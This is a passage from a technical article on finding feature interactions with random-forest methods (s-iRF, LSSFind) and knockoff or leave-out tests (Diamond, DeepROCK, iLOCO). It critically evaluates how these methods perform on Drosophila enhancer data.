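The stability score records only whether the search returned a set. s-iRF adds two measures that the computer calculates directly from the forest. The first is prevalence:

prev(*S*, *C*) = (1/*T*) × ∑ *n*ₜ(*S*, *C*) / *n*ₜ(*C*), summed over trees *t* = 1, …, *T*.

Here *n*ₜ(*C*) is the number of observations that tree *t* sends to leaves predicting class *C*, and *n*ₜ(*S*, *C*) is the number of those whose path contains the signed interaction *S*. Unlike the stability score, prevalence does not depend on the number or shape of the intersection trees.

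The second measure, precision, is the share of positive outcomes where the rule is active:

prec(*C*, *S*) = (1/*T*) × ∑ *m*ₜ(*S*, *C*) / *m*ₜ(*S*), summed over the same trees.

In this formula, *m*ₜ(*S*) is the number of observations whose path in tree *t* contains *S*, and *m*ₜ(*S*, *C*) is the number of those that belong to class *C*. Kumbier and colleagues calculate precision on held-out data because fully grown trees fit their training data too closely.

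A rule can have high precision but low prevalence, or the reverse. In the fly data, high binding of both Giant and Zelda has a prevalence of 22% among active leaves and a precision of 60%. High binding of both Bicoid and Giant is slightly more precise, at 66%, but has a prevalence of only 1.6%. Which rule is more interesting depends on whether a researcher wants a general mechanism or a specialised one.

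### The three null metrics

Prevalence and precision can both be high for uninteresting reasons, so Kumbier and colleagues define three null importance metrics, each comparing a signed interaction with what some simpler structure would produce. A value of zero or less means that the simpler structure is a sufficient explanation.

The class difference in prevalence is prev(*S*, *C*) minus the prevalence of *S* among leaves that predict the other class. It removes sets that are common on all paths, for example because reweighting has made their features frequent candidates everywhere. The metric works better with signed interactions. If {A+, B+} lies on 40% of the active paths and {A−, B+} on 40% of the inactive paths, the unsigned pair {A, B} has the same prevalence in both classes, so its difference is zero even though each signed form is a good predictor.

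The second metric, independence of feature selection, asks how often the features would share a path if one of them had been selected independently of the rest. For a pair, it is

*I*(A+, B+) = prev({A+, B+}) − prev({A+}) × prev({B+}),

with all three prevalences taken among leaves of class *C*. Kumbier and colleagues introduced it because, after reweighting, features often share paths whether or not they interact. For larger sets, the computer removes each feature in turn, compares the prevalence of the whole set with the product for the two parts, and takes the largest difference.

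The third metric, increase in precision, is the smallest gain in precision over any subset with one feature fewer. It removes features that add nothing to the prediction, such as a third feature that usually occurs with A and B. It also removes a misleading sign that OR rules produce. A tree that splits on A first sends the pieces of DNA with abundant A straight to an active leaf, then splits the others on B, which gives the path {A−, B+}. This path suggests that A represses the enhancer, but B+ alone predicts activity just as precisely, so the increase is zero.

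### A stable pair that fails

The additive pair from the earlier sections, which had the highest possible stability score, illustrates the second metric. The example has 100 pieces of DNA with neither protein abundant, 100 with only A, 100 with only B and 100 with both. It assumes that every path splits once on each protein and that later splits on other features separate active pieces from inactive ones, so all the active pieces end in active leaves. The right-hand column gives the same calculation for a pair that works only in combination.

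| | Additive pair | Non-additive pair |
|---|---|---|
| Active pieces (neither, A, B, both) | 10, 30, 40, 60 | 10, 10, 10, 60 |
| Prevalence of A+ | 90/140 = 0.643 | 70/90 = 0.778 |
| Prevalence of B+ | 100/140 = 0.714 | 70/90 = 0.778 |
| Prevalence of {A+, B+} | 60/140 = 0.429 | 60/90 = 0.667 |
| Class difference in prevalence | 0.275 | 0.538 |
| Independence of feature selection | −0.031 | 0.062 |
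| Increase in precision | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Both pairs are prevalent enough for the search to return them in nearly every bootstrap sample. The additive pair also passes two of the three null metrics, because it is more common among active leaves and each protein improves the prediction. It fails only the independence metric. A+ and B+ would appear together on 45.9% of the active paths if the forest selected them independently, but they appear together on 42.9%, because many pieces are active when only one of the proteins is abundant.

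The example also shows that the metric measures interaction on a multiplicative scale. Let *q*₀₀, *q*₁₀, *q*₀₁ and *q*₁₁ be the probabilities of activity with neither protein, only A, only B, and both. Under the assumptions above, and if A and B occur independently, *I* has the same sign as *q*₁₁*q*₀₀ − *q*₁₀*q*₀₁. This expression is zero when each protein multiplies the baseline probability separately, as with 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, even though additive effects would give 40% with both proteins. The metric therefore rejects pairs whose joint effect is more than additive but less than multiplicative.

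A set that lies on every active path scores 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the metric would reject a rule that accounts for all the active cases. Random choice of candidates makes such complete coverage unlikely in a real forest. The metric can also wrongly accept sets of three or more. Because the preprint takes the largest difference, {A+, B+, C+} can pass when A and B depend on each other and C is unrelated to both. If C has a separate effect, it also raises the precision, and the set passes the whole screen as an apparent interaction of order 3.

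### Applying the filter

For every signed interaction that the search returned in at least one of the *B* bootstrap forests, the computer calculates all three metrics in each forest. It discards an interaction if any metric is zero or negative in more than a chosen share τ of the forests. Kumbier and colleagues used τ = 0.5 on their fly data because it improved their simulation results without being too conservative.

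This rule is lenient because when the true value of a metric is zero, the estimate will be positive about as often as negative, so roughly half of such sets will pass that metric. Lowering τ to 0.1 makes the filter stricter, but neither setting has a known false positive rate. For weak genetic signals, lo-siRF adds a permutation test.

### How s-iRF compared with iRF in simulations

Kumbier and colleagues compared the signed and unsigned searches in six simulations, made by applying three rules to two kinds of data. One kind had 1,000 observations of 50 independent, normally distributed features. The other used real measurements of protein binding at 7,808 pieces of fly DNA, in which many features are correlated. In both cases, the outcomes came from a known rule:

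1. The first rule gave an 80% chance of activity when four particular features were all high. For the independent features, the thresholds were such that this happened in 10% of observations.
2. The second gave the same chance when two of four features were high and the other two low, or the reverse.
3. The third had two separate groups of three features. Each group added 40 percentage points to the probability of activity when all its members were high.

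They ran each search for up to 25 iterations with 100 bootstrap samples, chose the most accurate iteration, and ranked the returned sets by the difference in their prevalence between classes. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every correct set ranks above every false one. A set counted as correct if all its members belonged to the same AND rule, and for s-iRF their signs also had to match the rule.

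With the first rule and independent features, both methods were almost perfect. On the fly data, the unsigned search scored 0.8 and the signed search 0.99, with or without the filter. Large false sets caused most of the difference. The unsigned search had merged several signed sets, each too rare to matter, into one unsigned set that looked common.

The signed search also did better with the second rule, although its task was harder. The four features have 16 signed forms, and only two were correct, whereas the unsigned search just had to return the four features.

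The third rule is the most informative because two features from different groups have purely additive effects on the probability. The original iRF simulations included no such pairs. The unsigned search returned many sets that mixed the two groups, and its score fell considerably. Adding signs improved the ranking substantially even before filtering, and the filter improved it further. This fits the calculation above. Active observations usually satisfy one rule or the other, so features from different groups share active paths less often than independence would predict.

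Ranking by class difference gave better results than ranking by independence or precision in every simulation, so the null metrics are more useful for discarding candidates than for ordering those that remain.

### What the metrics cannot exclude

The screen's greatest weakness is that correlated features can stand in for one another. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014) object in *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* that work on random forests sometimes uses "interaction", "correlation" and "conditional dependence" inconsistently. The distinction matters for the independence metric because it measures whether features depend on each other along the paths, and both interaction and ordinary correlation in the data can produce such dependence.

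A purely additive pair can pass all three tests if A and B tend to occur together. Suppose 40% of pieces have both in abundance, 40% have neither, 10% have only A and 10% have only B, which gives a correlation of 0.6. The probabilities of activity stay at 10%, 30%, 40% and 60%. Among the active pieces, 77% now have A+, 80% have B+ and 69% have both, compared with the 62% expected under independence. The metric therefore rises from −0.03 to +0.07. The class difference is 0.44, and the increase in precision is 0.04.

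A pair can pass even when neither protein has any effect. Suppose an unmeasured protein, abundant half the time and scarce the other half, controls the enhancer, which is active 60% of the time when the protein is abundant and 10% when it is scarce. A and B each match its level in 80% of pieces, independently of one another. High A alone then has a precision of 50%, and high A with high B has a precision of 57%, because two imperfect indicators of the unmeasured protein are more reliable than one. The independence metric is 0.04 and the class difference is also positive, even though lowering A or B in the laboratory would not change the enhancer's activity.

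Substitution can also occur within a real interaction. If A interacts with C, and A′ is closely correlated with A, some trees will split on A′ instead, and {A′+, C+} may pass the screening for the same reasons as {A+, C+}. The fly simulations suggest that s-iRF can handle a realistic amount of correlation between proteins, but the simulated data included every protein in the rule. Genetic data often lack the causal variant but contain its neighbours.

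Screening also cannot recover an interaction that the search missed, because the null metrics apply only to sets that the search returns. iRF uses Gini importance as its feature weights. In simulations of genetic data, Wright and colleagues found that Gini importance usually picked up variants that acted through an interaction, but that separate effects of other variants masked them. A masked variant rarely becomes a candidate in the later forests.

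Later work has tried to give such screens a known error rate. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) presents Diamond, which assigns each candidate the lowest false discovery rate (the expected share of false findings among those reported) at which the procedure would select it. Diamond works with several kinds of model, including neural networks and boosted trees. Its developers applied it to the same fly enhancers, adding 13 chemical marks on the DNA-packaging proteins as features. They describe an interaction between the proteins Snail and Twist in which high levels of Twist suppress Snail's contribution to predicted activity. That pair is not among the 41 signed interactions that s-iRF reported.

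## When the search can be relied on to find the true interaction

Simulations show how iRF performs on particular rules and datasets, while a proof can cover a whole class of rules. iRF is too complex for a full mathematical analysis, so in 2022 Behr and colleagues analysed a simplified relative called LSSFind. They proved that, under certain conditions, LSSFind finds the true interactions if it has enough data. The proof does not give an error rate for a particular dataset, which other researchers have tried to provide with different methods.

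### A model made of threshold rules

The proof assumes a locally spiky sparse (LSS) model, in which the average outcome is a sum of AND rules:

E(*Y* | *X*) = β₀ + ∑ⱼ βⱼ × ∏ₖ 1[*X*ₖ is on the required side of γₖ]

The sum runs over the rules, and the product runs over the features *k* in rule *j*. Each γₖ is a threshold, and βⱼ is the amount by which rule *j* changes the outcome when all its conditions hold. No feature appears in more than one rule. Features in the same rule act only in combination, and the effects of different rules add up. A rule with one feature gives that feature an effect of its own.

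Earlier theory on random forests mostly assumed that the outcome changes smoothly with the features. Behr and colleagues instead chose threshold rules because gene regulation and cell signalling often involve jumps.

### A random walk down the tree

Depth-weighted prevalence (DWP) is the probability that a random walk down a random tree meets every member of a set of signed features (features marked + or − for high or low values). The walk starts at the top and turns left or right with equal probability at each split, regardless of how many observations fall on each side. It therefore follows any given path of *d* splits with probability 2⁻ᵈ. A split counts only if it lowers the variance of the outcome by more than a small cut-off ε. As in s-iRF, the first such split on a feature determines its sign.

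Behr and colleagues illustrate the idea with two features, *X*₁ and *X*₂, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average outcome is 1 when both are at or below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data, half the trees split first on *X*₁ and half on *X*₂, because the two splits are equally good.

In a tree that starts with *X*₁, half the walks go to the high-*X*₁ side, where the outcome is always 0 and the path ends. The other half reach a split on *X*₂, and half of those go to the low-*X*₂ side. A quarter of all walks therefore contain {*X*₁−, *X*₂−}. The same holds for trees that start with *X*₂, so the true pair has a DWP of 2⁻².

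In trees that start with *X*₁, a quarter of the walks also contain {*X*₁−, *X*₂+}. In the other trees, a walk that takes the high-*X*₂ branch ends before it reaches *X*₁, so the average over all trees is only 1/8. The right-hand column below gives the same calculation for two features with purely additive effects, where every path contains both features.

| Signed set | Highest possible DWP | AND rule | Additive effects |
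|---|---|---|---|
| {*X*₁−, *X*₂−} | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| {*X*₁−, *X*₂+} or {*X*₁+, *X*₂−} | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| {*X*₁+, *X*₂+} | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Either feature alone, with either sign | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Under the AND rule, only the true pair reaches the highest possible value for a set of its size. When the effects of two genes are additive, the pair also reaches that value, but each gene alone reaches the highest possible value for a set of one.

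### Why the theorem holds

A set of *s* signed features has a DWP of at most 2⁻ˢ for any data, because a walk that meets the whole set must take the required turn at *s* different features, each with probability one half.

A true rule reaches this bound because a wrong turn is the only way to miss one of its features. Until the walk makes a wrong turn, the rule's remaining features still affect the outcome, so a deep enough tree will split on them. Sets that combine several complete rules also reach the bound, which explains the additive pair. Other sets do not reach it because a walk can miss a member without taking a wrong turn, as happens with {*X*₁−, *X*₂+} in trees that start with *X*₂.

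The difficult part of the proof is moving from unlimited to limited data. When a tree splits on an irrelevant feature, every threshold is equally useless, so the chosen threshold does not converge as the number of observations grows. Behr and colleagues had to treat these splits separately from the useful ones.

### The LSSFind procedure

LSSFind turns the theorem into a search:

1. Grow a random forest and estimate the DWP of signed sets up to a chosen size.
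2. Keep each set *S* of *s* features for which 2ˢ × DWP(*S*) is at least 1 − η, where η is a small tolerance.
3. To isolate the individual rules, discard any set that contains a smaller set from the list.

(The third step comes from the theorem, not the algorithm. The inclusion sign in the 2022 text points the other way, but only the smallest sets can be individual rules.)

In the example, the true pair scores 1, the single features 0.75, and the wrong pairs 0.5 or 0, so any η below 0.25 isolates the true pair. More generally, the procedure is consistent, meaning that its probability of returning exactly the true rules, up to the chosen size, approaches 1 as the number of observations grows. Once ε is small enough, the suitable range of η does not depend on the size of the effects or the position of the thresholds.

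Even a consistent search may require a great deal of data. Behr and colleagues note that to recover a rule with *s* features, the number of observations and the number of trees must each be much larger than 2ˢ.

### Conditions that genomic data break

The ban on overlapping rules excludes many plausible interactions. Trait 2 in the opening table, written as rules, is 10 + 10A + 20B + 20AB, so A and B each appear in two rules. With unlimited data, every path splits on both features, as in the additive case, so LSSFind would report two separate effects and miss the interaction. Trait 3 meets the condition because neither variant has an effect alone, but interacting genes often have separate effects too.

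Overlap can also make it ambiguous which interactions are the true ones. An outcome that occurs when two features are both low or both high can be written as the sum of two AND rules, one for each case. It can also be written as 1 minus the sum of two other AND rules, one for each mixed combination. The two forms are equal, so no dataset could reveal which pair of rules is the true one. Overlap is likely among fly proteins, since Giant appears with Zelda in one s-iRF candidate and with Bicoid in another.

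The second condition is that all features are independent, which rarely holds for protein binding or neighbouring variants. Behr and colleagues suggest using only variants that lie far apart on the genome, though this may discard the causal variant. The proof also requires continuous features, but a genotype can only be 0, 1 or 2.

Third, the number of relevant features must stay fixed as the dataset grows, although the number of irrelevant ones may increase. Many human traits depend on far more weak-effect variants than fit on one path, so a forest handles such traits badly. In an early version of their paper, *Iterative Random Forests to detect predictive and stable high-order interactions* (2017), iRF's developers also warned that reweighting may reduce accuracy when many features matter.

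The last important condition is that the forest must consider a fixed share of all *p* features at each split. If it considers too few, many splits use irrelevant features, and a tree may run out of observations before it reaches the relevant ones. If it considers all, the strongest feature always comes first. If *X*₁ were slightly stronger than *X*₂ in the example, every tree would start with *X*₁. *X*₁ alone would then reach its bound of 0.5, and LSSFind would report it instead of the pair.

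The theorem guarantees only a small gap between true rules and other sets. With four relevant features among a very large number, a false set must fall at least 0.6% below its bound if the forest considers a third of the features at each split. The guaranteed gap rises to 3% if the forest considers half, which is close to the best choice according to the theory. Under iRF's default of √*p*, or 16 of 253 features, the gap would be about three parts in a million, and it shrinks toward zero as *p* grows. The actual gap may be much larger. iRF's reweighting also makes relevant features more frequent candidates, but the proof does not cover reweighting.

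### How iRF differs from the analysed procedure

| | LSSFind | iRF |
|---|---|---|
| Data for each tree | The whole dataset | A bootstrap sample |
| Handling of irrelevant features | A fixed cut-off, ε | Repeated reweighting |
| Weight of a path | Depends on its depth | Number of observations in the leaf |
| Search for sets | All sets with a high enough DWP | Random intersection trees |
| Final selection | DWP close to its bound | Stability score |

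The proof thus supports the idea that sets of features on shared paths carry information about interactions, but it does not apply to the output of iRF. The proof measures impurity by variance, whereas iRF uses Gini impurity. This difference does not change the splits for yes-or-no outcomes coded as 0 and 1, because Gini impurity is then twice the variance.

Behr and colleagues tested LSSFind on simulated data with 1,000 observations of 20 features. When the data followed a single rule of two, three or four features, LSSFind almost always found it. When there were two rules, it usually found both if each had two features, unless the noise was strong, but it rarely found the correct sets if each had three or four. It also did worse when features were strongly correlated or rules overlapped, though weak correlation did little harm.

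They then compared LSSFind with signed iRF, using a stability cut-off of 0.5 for iRF. When they gave credit for every relevant feature that appeared in any reported set, iRF did as well as LSSFind on simple problems and better on complex ones. When a set had to match a true rule exactly, including its signs, LSSFind did better. iRF therefore seems better at finding the features involved than at grouping them correctly, and a laboratory that wants to test a particular pair needs the correct grouping. One likely reason for the grouping errors is that iRF often returns subsets of a rule alongside the rule itself.

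### False discovery rates from knockoffs

A biologist with 20 candidates needs to know how many are likely to be false, and neither consistency nor the stability score provides this number. Methods that control the false discovery rate (FDR) aim to keep the expected proportion of false candidates below a chosen level. In *DeepROCK*, Chen, Noble and Lu (2023) developed such a method for pairs of features in neural networks. With Yifan Jiang, they extended it into Diamond, which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in September 2025, according to UW-Madison's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease-leading biomarker interactions*. The results below come from its 2024 preprint.

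Both methods rely on knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that act as a negative control. The computer generates them without using the outcome, so they add no information about it once the original features are known. They must also match the correlations among the originals so closely that swapping any feature with its knockoff would leave the joint distribution unchanged. A model then trains on the originals and knockoffs and gives every pair an interaction score. Since a pair that includes a knockoff cannot be a real interaction, the number of these pairs that score high indicates how many original pairs did so by chance.

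Diamond estimates the FDR above a given score as

(*N*ₖ − 2*N*ₖₖ) / *N*ₒ,

where *N*ₒ is the number of pairs of original features, *N*ₖ the number of pairs with at least one knockoff, and *N*ₖₖ the number with two. Suppose that 40 original pairs exceed the cut-off, along with 10 pairs that contain a knockoff, of which 2 contain two. The estimated FDR is (10 − 4)/40, or 15%.

The subtraction corrects for double counting. When both members of a false pair are irrelevant, each is equally likely to be an original or a knockoff. The 2 pairs with two knockoffs therefore suggest 2 false original pairs and 4 mixed pairs. The other 4 mixed pairs combine a relevant feature with a knockoff, and each suggests one more false original pair, so the estimated total is 6 false original pairs.

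This calculation works only if false original pairs and knockoff pairs have similar scores. Ordinary interaction scores violate this condition because they favour pairs of individually important features, even when the effects are additive. Knockoffs have no individual effects, so estimates of the number of false pairs based on them are too low. Chen and colleagues corrected for this in DeepROCK by dividing each pair's score by the square root of the product of its two features' individual importances. Diamond uses regression to predict each pair's score from the individual importances and identities of its features, then keeps the part of the score that the regression does not explain.

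*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* describes tests of Diamond on ten simulated outcomes with 20,000 observations and 30 features, 10 of them relevant. Diamond kept the FDR below the 20% target with every type of model, but failed to without the regression step. Its developers also report that Diamond still controlled the FDR when they replaced the knockoffs with invalid ones, made by shuffling each feature separately. But they had drawn the features at random from a uniform distribution, apparently independently of one another, and a shuffled copy of an independent feature is essentially a valid knockoff. The test therefore provides little evidence about robustness in correlated genomic data.

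An FDR also applies to a list, not to each pair on it. If a method with an FDR of 20% returns ten pairs, about two will be false on average, but the rate does not identify them.

### Results on the fly enhancers

Both knockoff methods were tested on the fly enhancer data from the original iRF study, and the results were checked against a list of well-known interactions that Basu and colleagues had compiled. With a target FDR of 10%, DeepROCK reported 17 pairs under one importance measure, of which 9 were on the list and another 3 were in a database of experimentally verified interactions. Under another measure it reported 14 pairs, of which 7 were on the list and another 4 were in the database.

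This leaves 5 of 17 and 3 of 14 pairs without direct support, more than the 10% target would suggest. The error control may still have worked, because the record of known interactions is incomplete. A match with a known interaction also does not prove that two proteins interact in their effect on enhancers, since many proteins that bind each other may have additive effects. Chen and colleagues explain the unsupported pairs as indirect, meaning that A appears to interact with C because both interact with B. This is weak evidence, because such chains are easy to find among proteins with many partners.

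For Diamond, the number of listed pairs among the top five depended on the model.

| Method | Listed pairs among the top five |
|---|---|
| Diamond with a standard neural network or boosted trees | 3 |
| Diamond with a factorization machine | 4 |
| Diamond with a transformer | 5 |
| Two methods based on permutation p-values | 0 |

Another comparison method, which derived a pair's FDR from the FDRs of its individual features, returned listed pairs along with many others. Diamond assigned nearly all pairs the same FDR when used with one newer type of neural network, which made its results there uninformative. The comparison did not include iRF, so it cannot show whether iRF or Diamond is more accurate on the fly data. Unlike iRF, Diamond and DeepROCK are limited to pairs.

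### Confidence intervals for interactions

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, measure an interaction by the loss of accuracy when a model has to do without certain features. Let Δⱼ be the increase in prediction error after retraining without feature *j*, and Δⱼₖ the increase after retraining without both *j* and *k*. Then

iLOCO = Δⱼ + Δₖ − Δⱼₖ.

For the earlier two-feature rule, a perfect model has zero squared error if the outcome has no noise. Without *X*₁, the model has to predict 0.5 whenever *X*₂ is low, which gives an average error of 0.125. Removing *X*₂ instead has the same effect, and removing both raises the error to 0.1875. The iLOCO value is therefore 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.1875 = 0.0625. When independent features have additive effects, the increases in error from removing each one sum to the increase from removing both, so the value is zero. Trait 2, which LSSFind would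 miss, gets a positive value.

In the simplest version, the computer trains four models on part of the data: one with all features, one without *j*, one without *k*, and one without both. It then calculates the iLOCO value for each held-out observation. The average and spread of these values give the usual confidence interval for their mean. If the interval lies above zero, the data support an interaction in the fitted models.

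A faster version trains thousands of small models on random subsets of observations and features. To predict an observation without feature *j*, it averages the models that used neither that observation nor *j*, without retraining. In simulations, nominal 90% intervals for a pair without an interaction contained the correct value slightly more than 90% of the time. The simpler version reached 90% coverage only with large enough samples.

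Little and colleagues compared iLOCO with iRF on simulated data with 500 observations and 10 features. In two scenarios with a real interaction between the first two features, iLOCO ranked that pair first more often than iRF did. However, the interactions were based on products of continuous features rather than the threshold rules that suit decision trees. On the largest dataset, with 500 features and 10,000 observations, iRF took 77 seconds and the fast version of iLOCO took 194. The real datasets concerned car ratings and cocktail recipes, so this study doesn't compare the methods on fly enhancers either.

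Correlation causes a different problem for iLOCO than for iRF. If two important features carry nearly the same information, removing one barely reduces prediction accuracy, while removing both reduces it a lot, so the iLOCO value becomes negative. Little and colleagues treat this as a useful way to detect correlated features, but it also means that correlation could cancel out a real interaction's effect on the value.

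The intervals describe the interaction in a trained model, which may differ from the one in nature. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) shows that, in an example with boosted trees, tests that refit the model or leave features out returned lists of interactions that were almost all false. The trees had learned spurious interactions, and the tests correctly detected them in the model. The paper proposes LENS, a method that selects pairs by independent replication. In simulations with a target FDR of 5%, its actual FDR stayed below 0.7%, but those simulations generated the test's input values directly, without fitting a model.

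## Checking the results against known biology

Researchers know which interactions are real in a simulation but not in an embryo, so the iRF and s-iRF papers compare the interactions they found with ones that biologists had already published. They do this for three problems: which pieces of fly DNA act as enhancers, where in the fly embryo certain genes are active, and which segments of human genes end up in the finished RNA. None of the comparisons involved new laboratory work.

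### Enhancers in the fly embryo

Basu and colleagues trained iRF to predict whether each of 7,809 pieces of fly DNA is an active enhancer. The features were how strongly each of 23 transcription factors binds the piece and the levels of 13 histone modifications (chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA). The labels came from earlier experiments in which biologists inserted each piece into the fly genome next to a reporter gene, whose activity shows up as a stain, and photographed the embryos. A piece counted as active if it switched on the reporter in a distinct pattern at an early stage of development.

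About 10% of the pieces were active. Basu and colleagues explain that biologists had chosen the pieces using prior knowledge, so this share is probably higher than in fly DNA generally. On 3,897 held-out pieces, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for random guessing. At the cut-off Basu and colleagues chose, 71% of the pieces that the forest predicted to be active were active, and the correlation between predicted and true labels was 0.43. These figures imply that the forest found only about 30% of the active pieces. It had not learned the rules that govern the other 70% well enough to predict their activity at that cut-off.

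The search returned 20 pairs of transcription factors with a stability score above 0.5. Basu and colleagues found earlier reports for 16 of them (80%), including all three pairs among Giant, Krüppel and Hunchback, which are the products of gap genes. Each gap gene is active in a broad band of the embryo, and an embryo without it lacks a block of neighbouring body segments. The Giant–Krüppel pair scored 1.0. The other two pairs scored 0.93 and 0.73 according to the main text, but 1.0 and 0.80 according to the appendix. These differences are minor, each amounting to two of the 30 bootstrap samples.

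### What counted as a known interaction

The abstract calls the 16 pairs "physical interactions", but the proteins in a pair need not touch each other. Under the definition in the appendix, a pair qualified if one protein regulates the other's gene, or if earlier work had linked joint binding of the two proteins to higher activity of other genes. Basu and colleagues also say that the sets iRF returns need not correspond to physical complexes.

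An interaction found by iRF is also different from one protein regulating the other's gene. Giant and Krüppel repress each other's genes, but the iRF result is that a piece of DNA with plenty of both proteins on it is likely to be an active enhancer. Mutual repression neither implies this nor rules it out.

Reports of joint binding are closer to the kind of interaction iRF is meant to detect, but they are based on the same kind of evidence, an association between binding and gene activity. Agreement with them suggests that the association is reproducible. It is weak evidence that the two proteins depend on each other, because proteins with purely additive effects would produce the same association in both datasets.

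The support is also concentrated in three papers, which the appendix cites for nine of the 16 pairs. Six of the 16 include Zelda, a protein that helps switch on the embryo's own genes for the first time. The appendix cites a 2011 paper by Harrison and colleagues for all six, and one by Nien and colleagues for five of them. The other three pairs all include Twist, and their only support is a 2008 paper by Li and colleagues. Since Zelda acts on so many early genes, a reader could probably find some documented link between it and most of the other factors.

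Another difficulty is that the binding data come from whole embryos, so two proteins can both have high values on a piece of DNA even if they bind it in different cells. This is a realistic possibility for Giant and Krüppel, because each helps keep the other's gene switched off.

### The missing base rate

The 23 factors form 253 pairs, which is coincidentally also the number of experiments in the splicing dataset. The 80% means little without knowing how many of the 253 pairs would pass the same literature check, which Basu and colleagues do not report. The table shows how the result for 20 randomly chosen pairs would depend on that number.

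| Share of all pairs already reported | Expected number among 20 random pairs | Chance of 16 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | practically zero |
| 50% | 10 | under 1% |
| 70% | 14 | about 23% |
| 80% | 16 | about 63% |

The average over all 253 pairs may not be the right comparison either, because the 20 stable pairs involve only eight factors: Giant, Zelda, Twist, Krüppel, Hunchback, Bicoid, Medea and Dichaete. The search returned 20 of the 28 possible pairs among these eight, and Giant and Twist each appear with all seven of the others. One would expect this if reweighting had concentrated the trees on a few strong features, so that most pairs of those features appeared together on decision paths.

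Without Medea and Dichaete, six factors and 15 pairs remain. The search returned 14 of the 15, and all 14 have support in the literature. It left out the pair of Bicoid and Hunchback, although Bicoid's activation of the *hunchback* gene is a textbook case of gene regulation and meets the first criterion. All 15 pairs therefore pass the check, so even a random selection from them would have scored 100%.

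The other six stable pairs contain Medea or Dichaete, and only two of them have support in the literature. Well-studied proteins accumulate more recorded interactions, so the four unsupported pairs may be real but unstudied. They may also be false, and the literature doesn't show which.

So the 80% is weak evidence that iRF can tell interacting pairs from other pairs. It is stronger evidence that iRF picks out factors that matter in the early embryo, but an ordinary ranking of single features might have done that too. A more informative check would apply the same criteria to all 253 pairs, preferably with readers who don't know the stability scores, and compare how often stable and unstable pairs are supported.

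The missing pairs also affect the evaluations of DeepROCK and Diamond, whose developers checked their results against the interactions that Basu and colleagues had compiled. The list in the appendix contains only pairs that iRF had returned, so a high score partly measures agreement with iRF, and a method gets no credit for finding the pair Bicoid and Hunchback.

### Three proteins on one enhancer

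Among the three-way interactions, Zelda, Giant and Twist had a stability score of 1.0, and Zelda, Giant and Krüppel had a score of 0.7. The literature contains almost no results to compare these with, because biologists have studied such interactions at only a handful of enhancers.

Basu and colleagues instead examined the set with Krüppel in the held-out data. They divided the DNA sequences at the median level of Krüppel binding and plotted the share of active enhancers in each half against the binding of Zelda and Giant. The share stayed below 10% at every level of Zelda and Giant binding when Krüppel binding was low, but rose to as much as 60% when Krüppel binding was high and both Zelda and Giant were abundant. They interpret this as an AND rule of order 3 that holds for a subset of the sequences.

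The s-iRF study includes a similar surface. The share of active pieces reached 23% when Giant and Krüppel were abundant but Zelda was not, and 64% when all three were abundant.

These surfaces are better evidence of an interaction than the stability score because they show the outcome for different combinations of the proteins. The effects are far from additive on the probability scale. If the effects of Zelda and Giant added to Krüppel's, the increase would be about the same in both halves of the data.

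Interaction is harder to judge on the multiplicative scale. Suppose the share rose from 1% to 7% where Krüppel was scarce and from 8.5% to 60% where it was abundant. Both increases are about sevenfold, so the effects would multiply without any further interaction, yet the first surface would look nearly flat on a plot that runs to 60%. Few pieces may also have little Krüppel but plenty of Zelda and Giant, because the binding patterns of these factors overlap.

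Basu and colleagues cite evidence that Zelda helps other proteins bind, and they consider their result broadly consistent with that role. But high levels of all three proteins could also mark open DNA, which proteins can reach easily. The three would then predict activity together even if some of them contributed nothing to it. The features did not include a direct measurement of how open the DNA was.

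### What the signed search kept

The s-iRF study repeated the enhancer analysis with 24 transcription factors and no histone marks. It ran up to 25 iterations on 50 bootstrap samples and applied the three null metrics. The results included 15 of the 20 stable pairs that iRF had found.

The share of pairs with published support was 80% both before the filter (16 of 20) and after it (12 of 15). It should have risen if the filter removed spurious pairs and published support indicated real ones. Four of the five removed pairs had support: Giant–Twist, Krüppel–Twist, Bicoid–Krüppel and Medea–Zelda. The fifth, Dichaete–Twist, had none.

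Twist helps to pattern the embryo from back to belly, whereas Giant and Krüppel pattern it from head to tail. The study explains the loss of Giant–Twist and Krüppel–Twist by arguing that the published evidence for interactions between these two systems is weaker, so a filter for interaction strength should remove them. But Hunchback–Twist and Bicoid–Twist also cross the two systems, and both passed the filter. The explanation does not cover Bicoid–Krüppel or Medea–Zelda.

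The signed search also returned 19 pairs that were not among the original 20, along with seven sets of three, including Zelda, Giant and Krüppel. It did not return the set of Zelda, Giant and Twist, although iRF had found that set in every bootstrap sample and the iRF paper's abstract named it as a candidate for follow-up experiments. A set with a perfect stability score therefore dropped out of the results after a reasonable change of method. The filter may not be the only reason, because the two analyses also used different features and settings.

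One of the seven sets, Giant, Hunchback and Krüppel, has experimental support of its own. All three act on the enhancer that controls the second of the seven stripes in which the gene *even-skipped* (*eve*) is active. In the fly data, high binding of all three has a precision of 62%, about six times the overall share of active pieces, and a prevalence of 8% among active leaves.

The match is only partial. Bicoid and Hunchback activate the stripe 2 enhancer, while Giant and Krüppel repress it and so set the stripe's front and back edges. The signed set omits Bicoid and marks Hunchback, Giant and Krüppel all with a plus. If the set were an AND rule for activation, removing Giant's binding sites would silence the enhancer, but losing Giant's repression lets the stripe spread towards the head instead. High binding of the three proteins can thus be a good sign of an active enhancer even though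 two of them restrict its activity.

The s-iRF study also used these three proteins to predict which known enhancers they control. Eleven enhancers had a predicted probability above 99%. Nine of them drive patterns along the head-to-tail axis, and seven lie next to known targets of gap genes. The predictions are plausible, but the enhancers came from a collection that also supplied labels for the training data. The study also doesn't report what percentage of active enhancers in general share these features.

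### The gap gene network

The second fly application started from images showing where genes are active in the embryo. Earlier work had reduced the images to 405 pixels and summarised them as 21 typical patterns. The s-iRF study used five of these patterns, which correspond to stripes along the body, and predicted which pixels belong to each one from the activity of the genes that encode the transcription factors.

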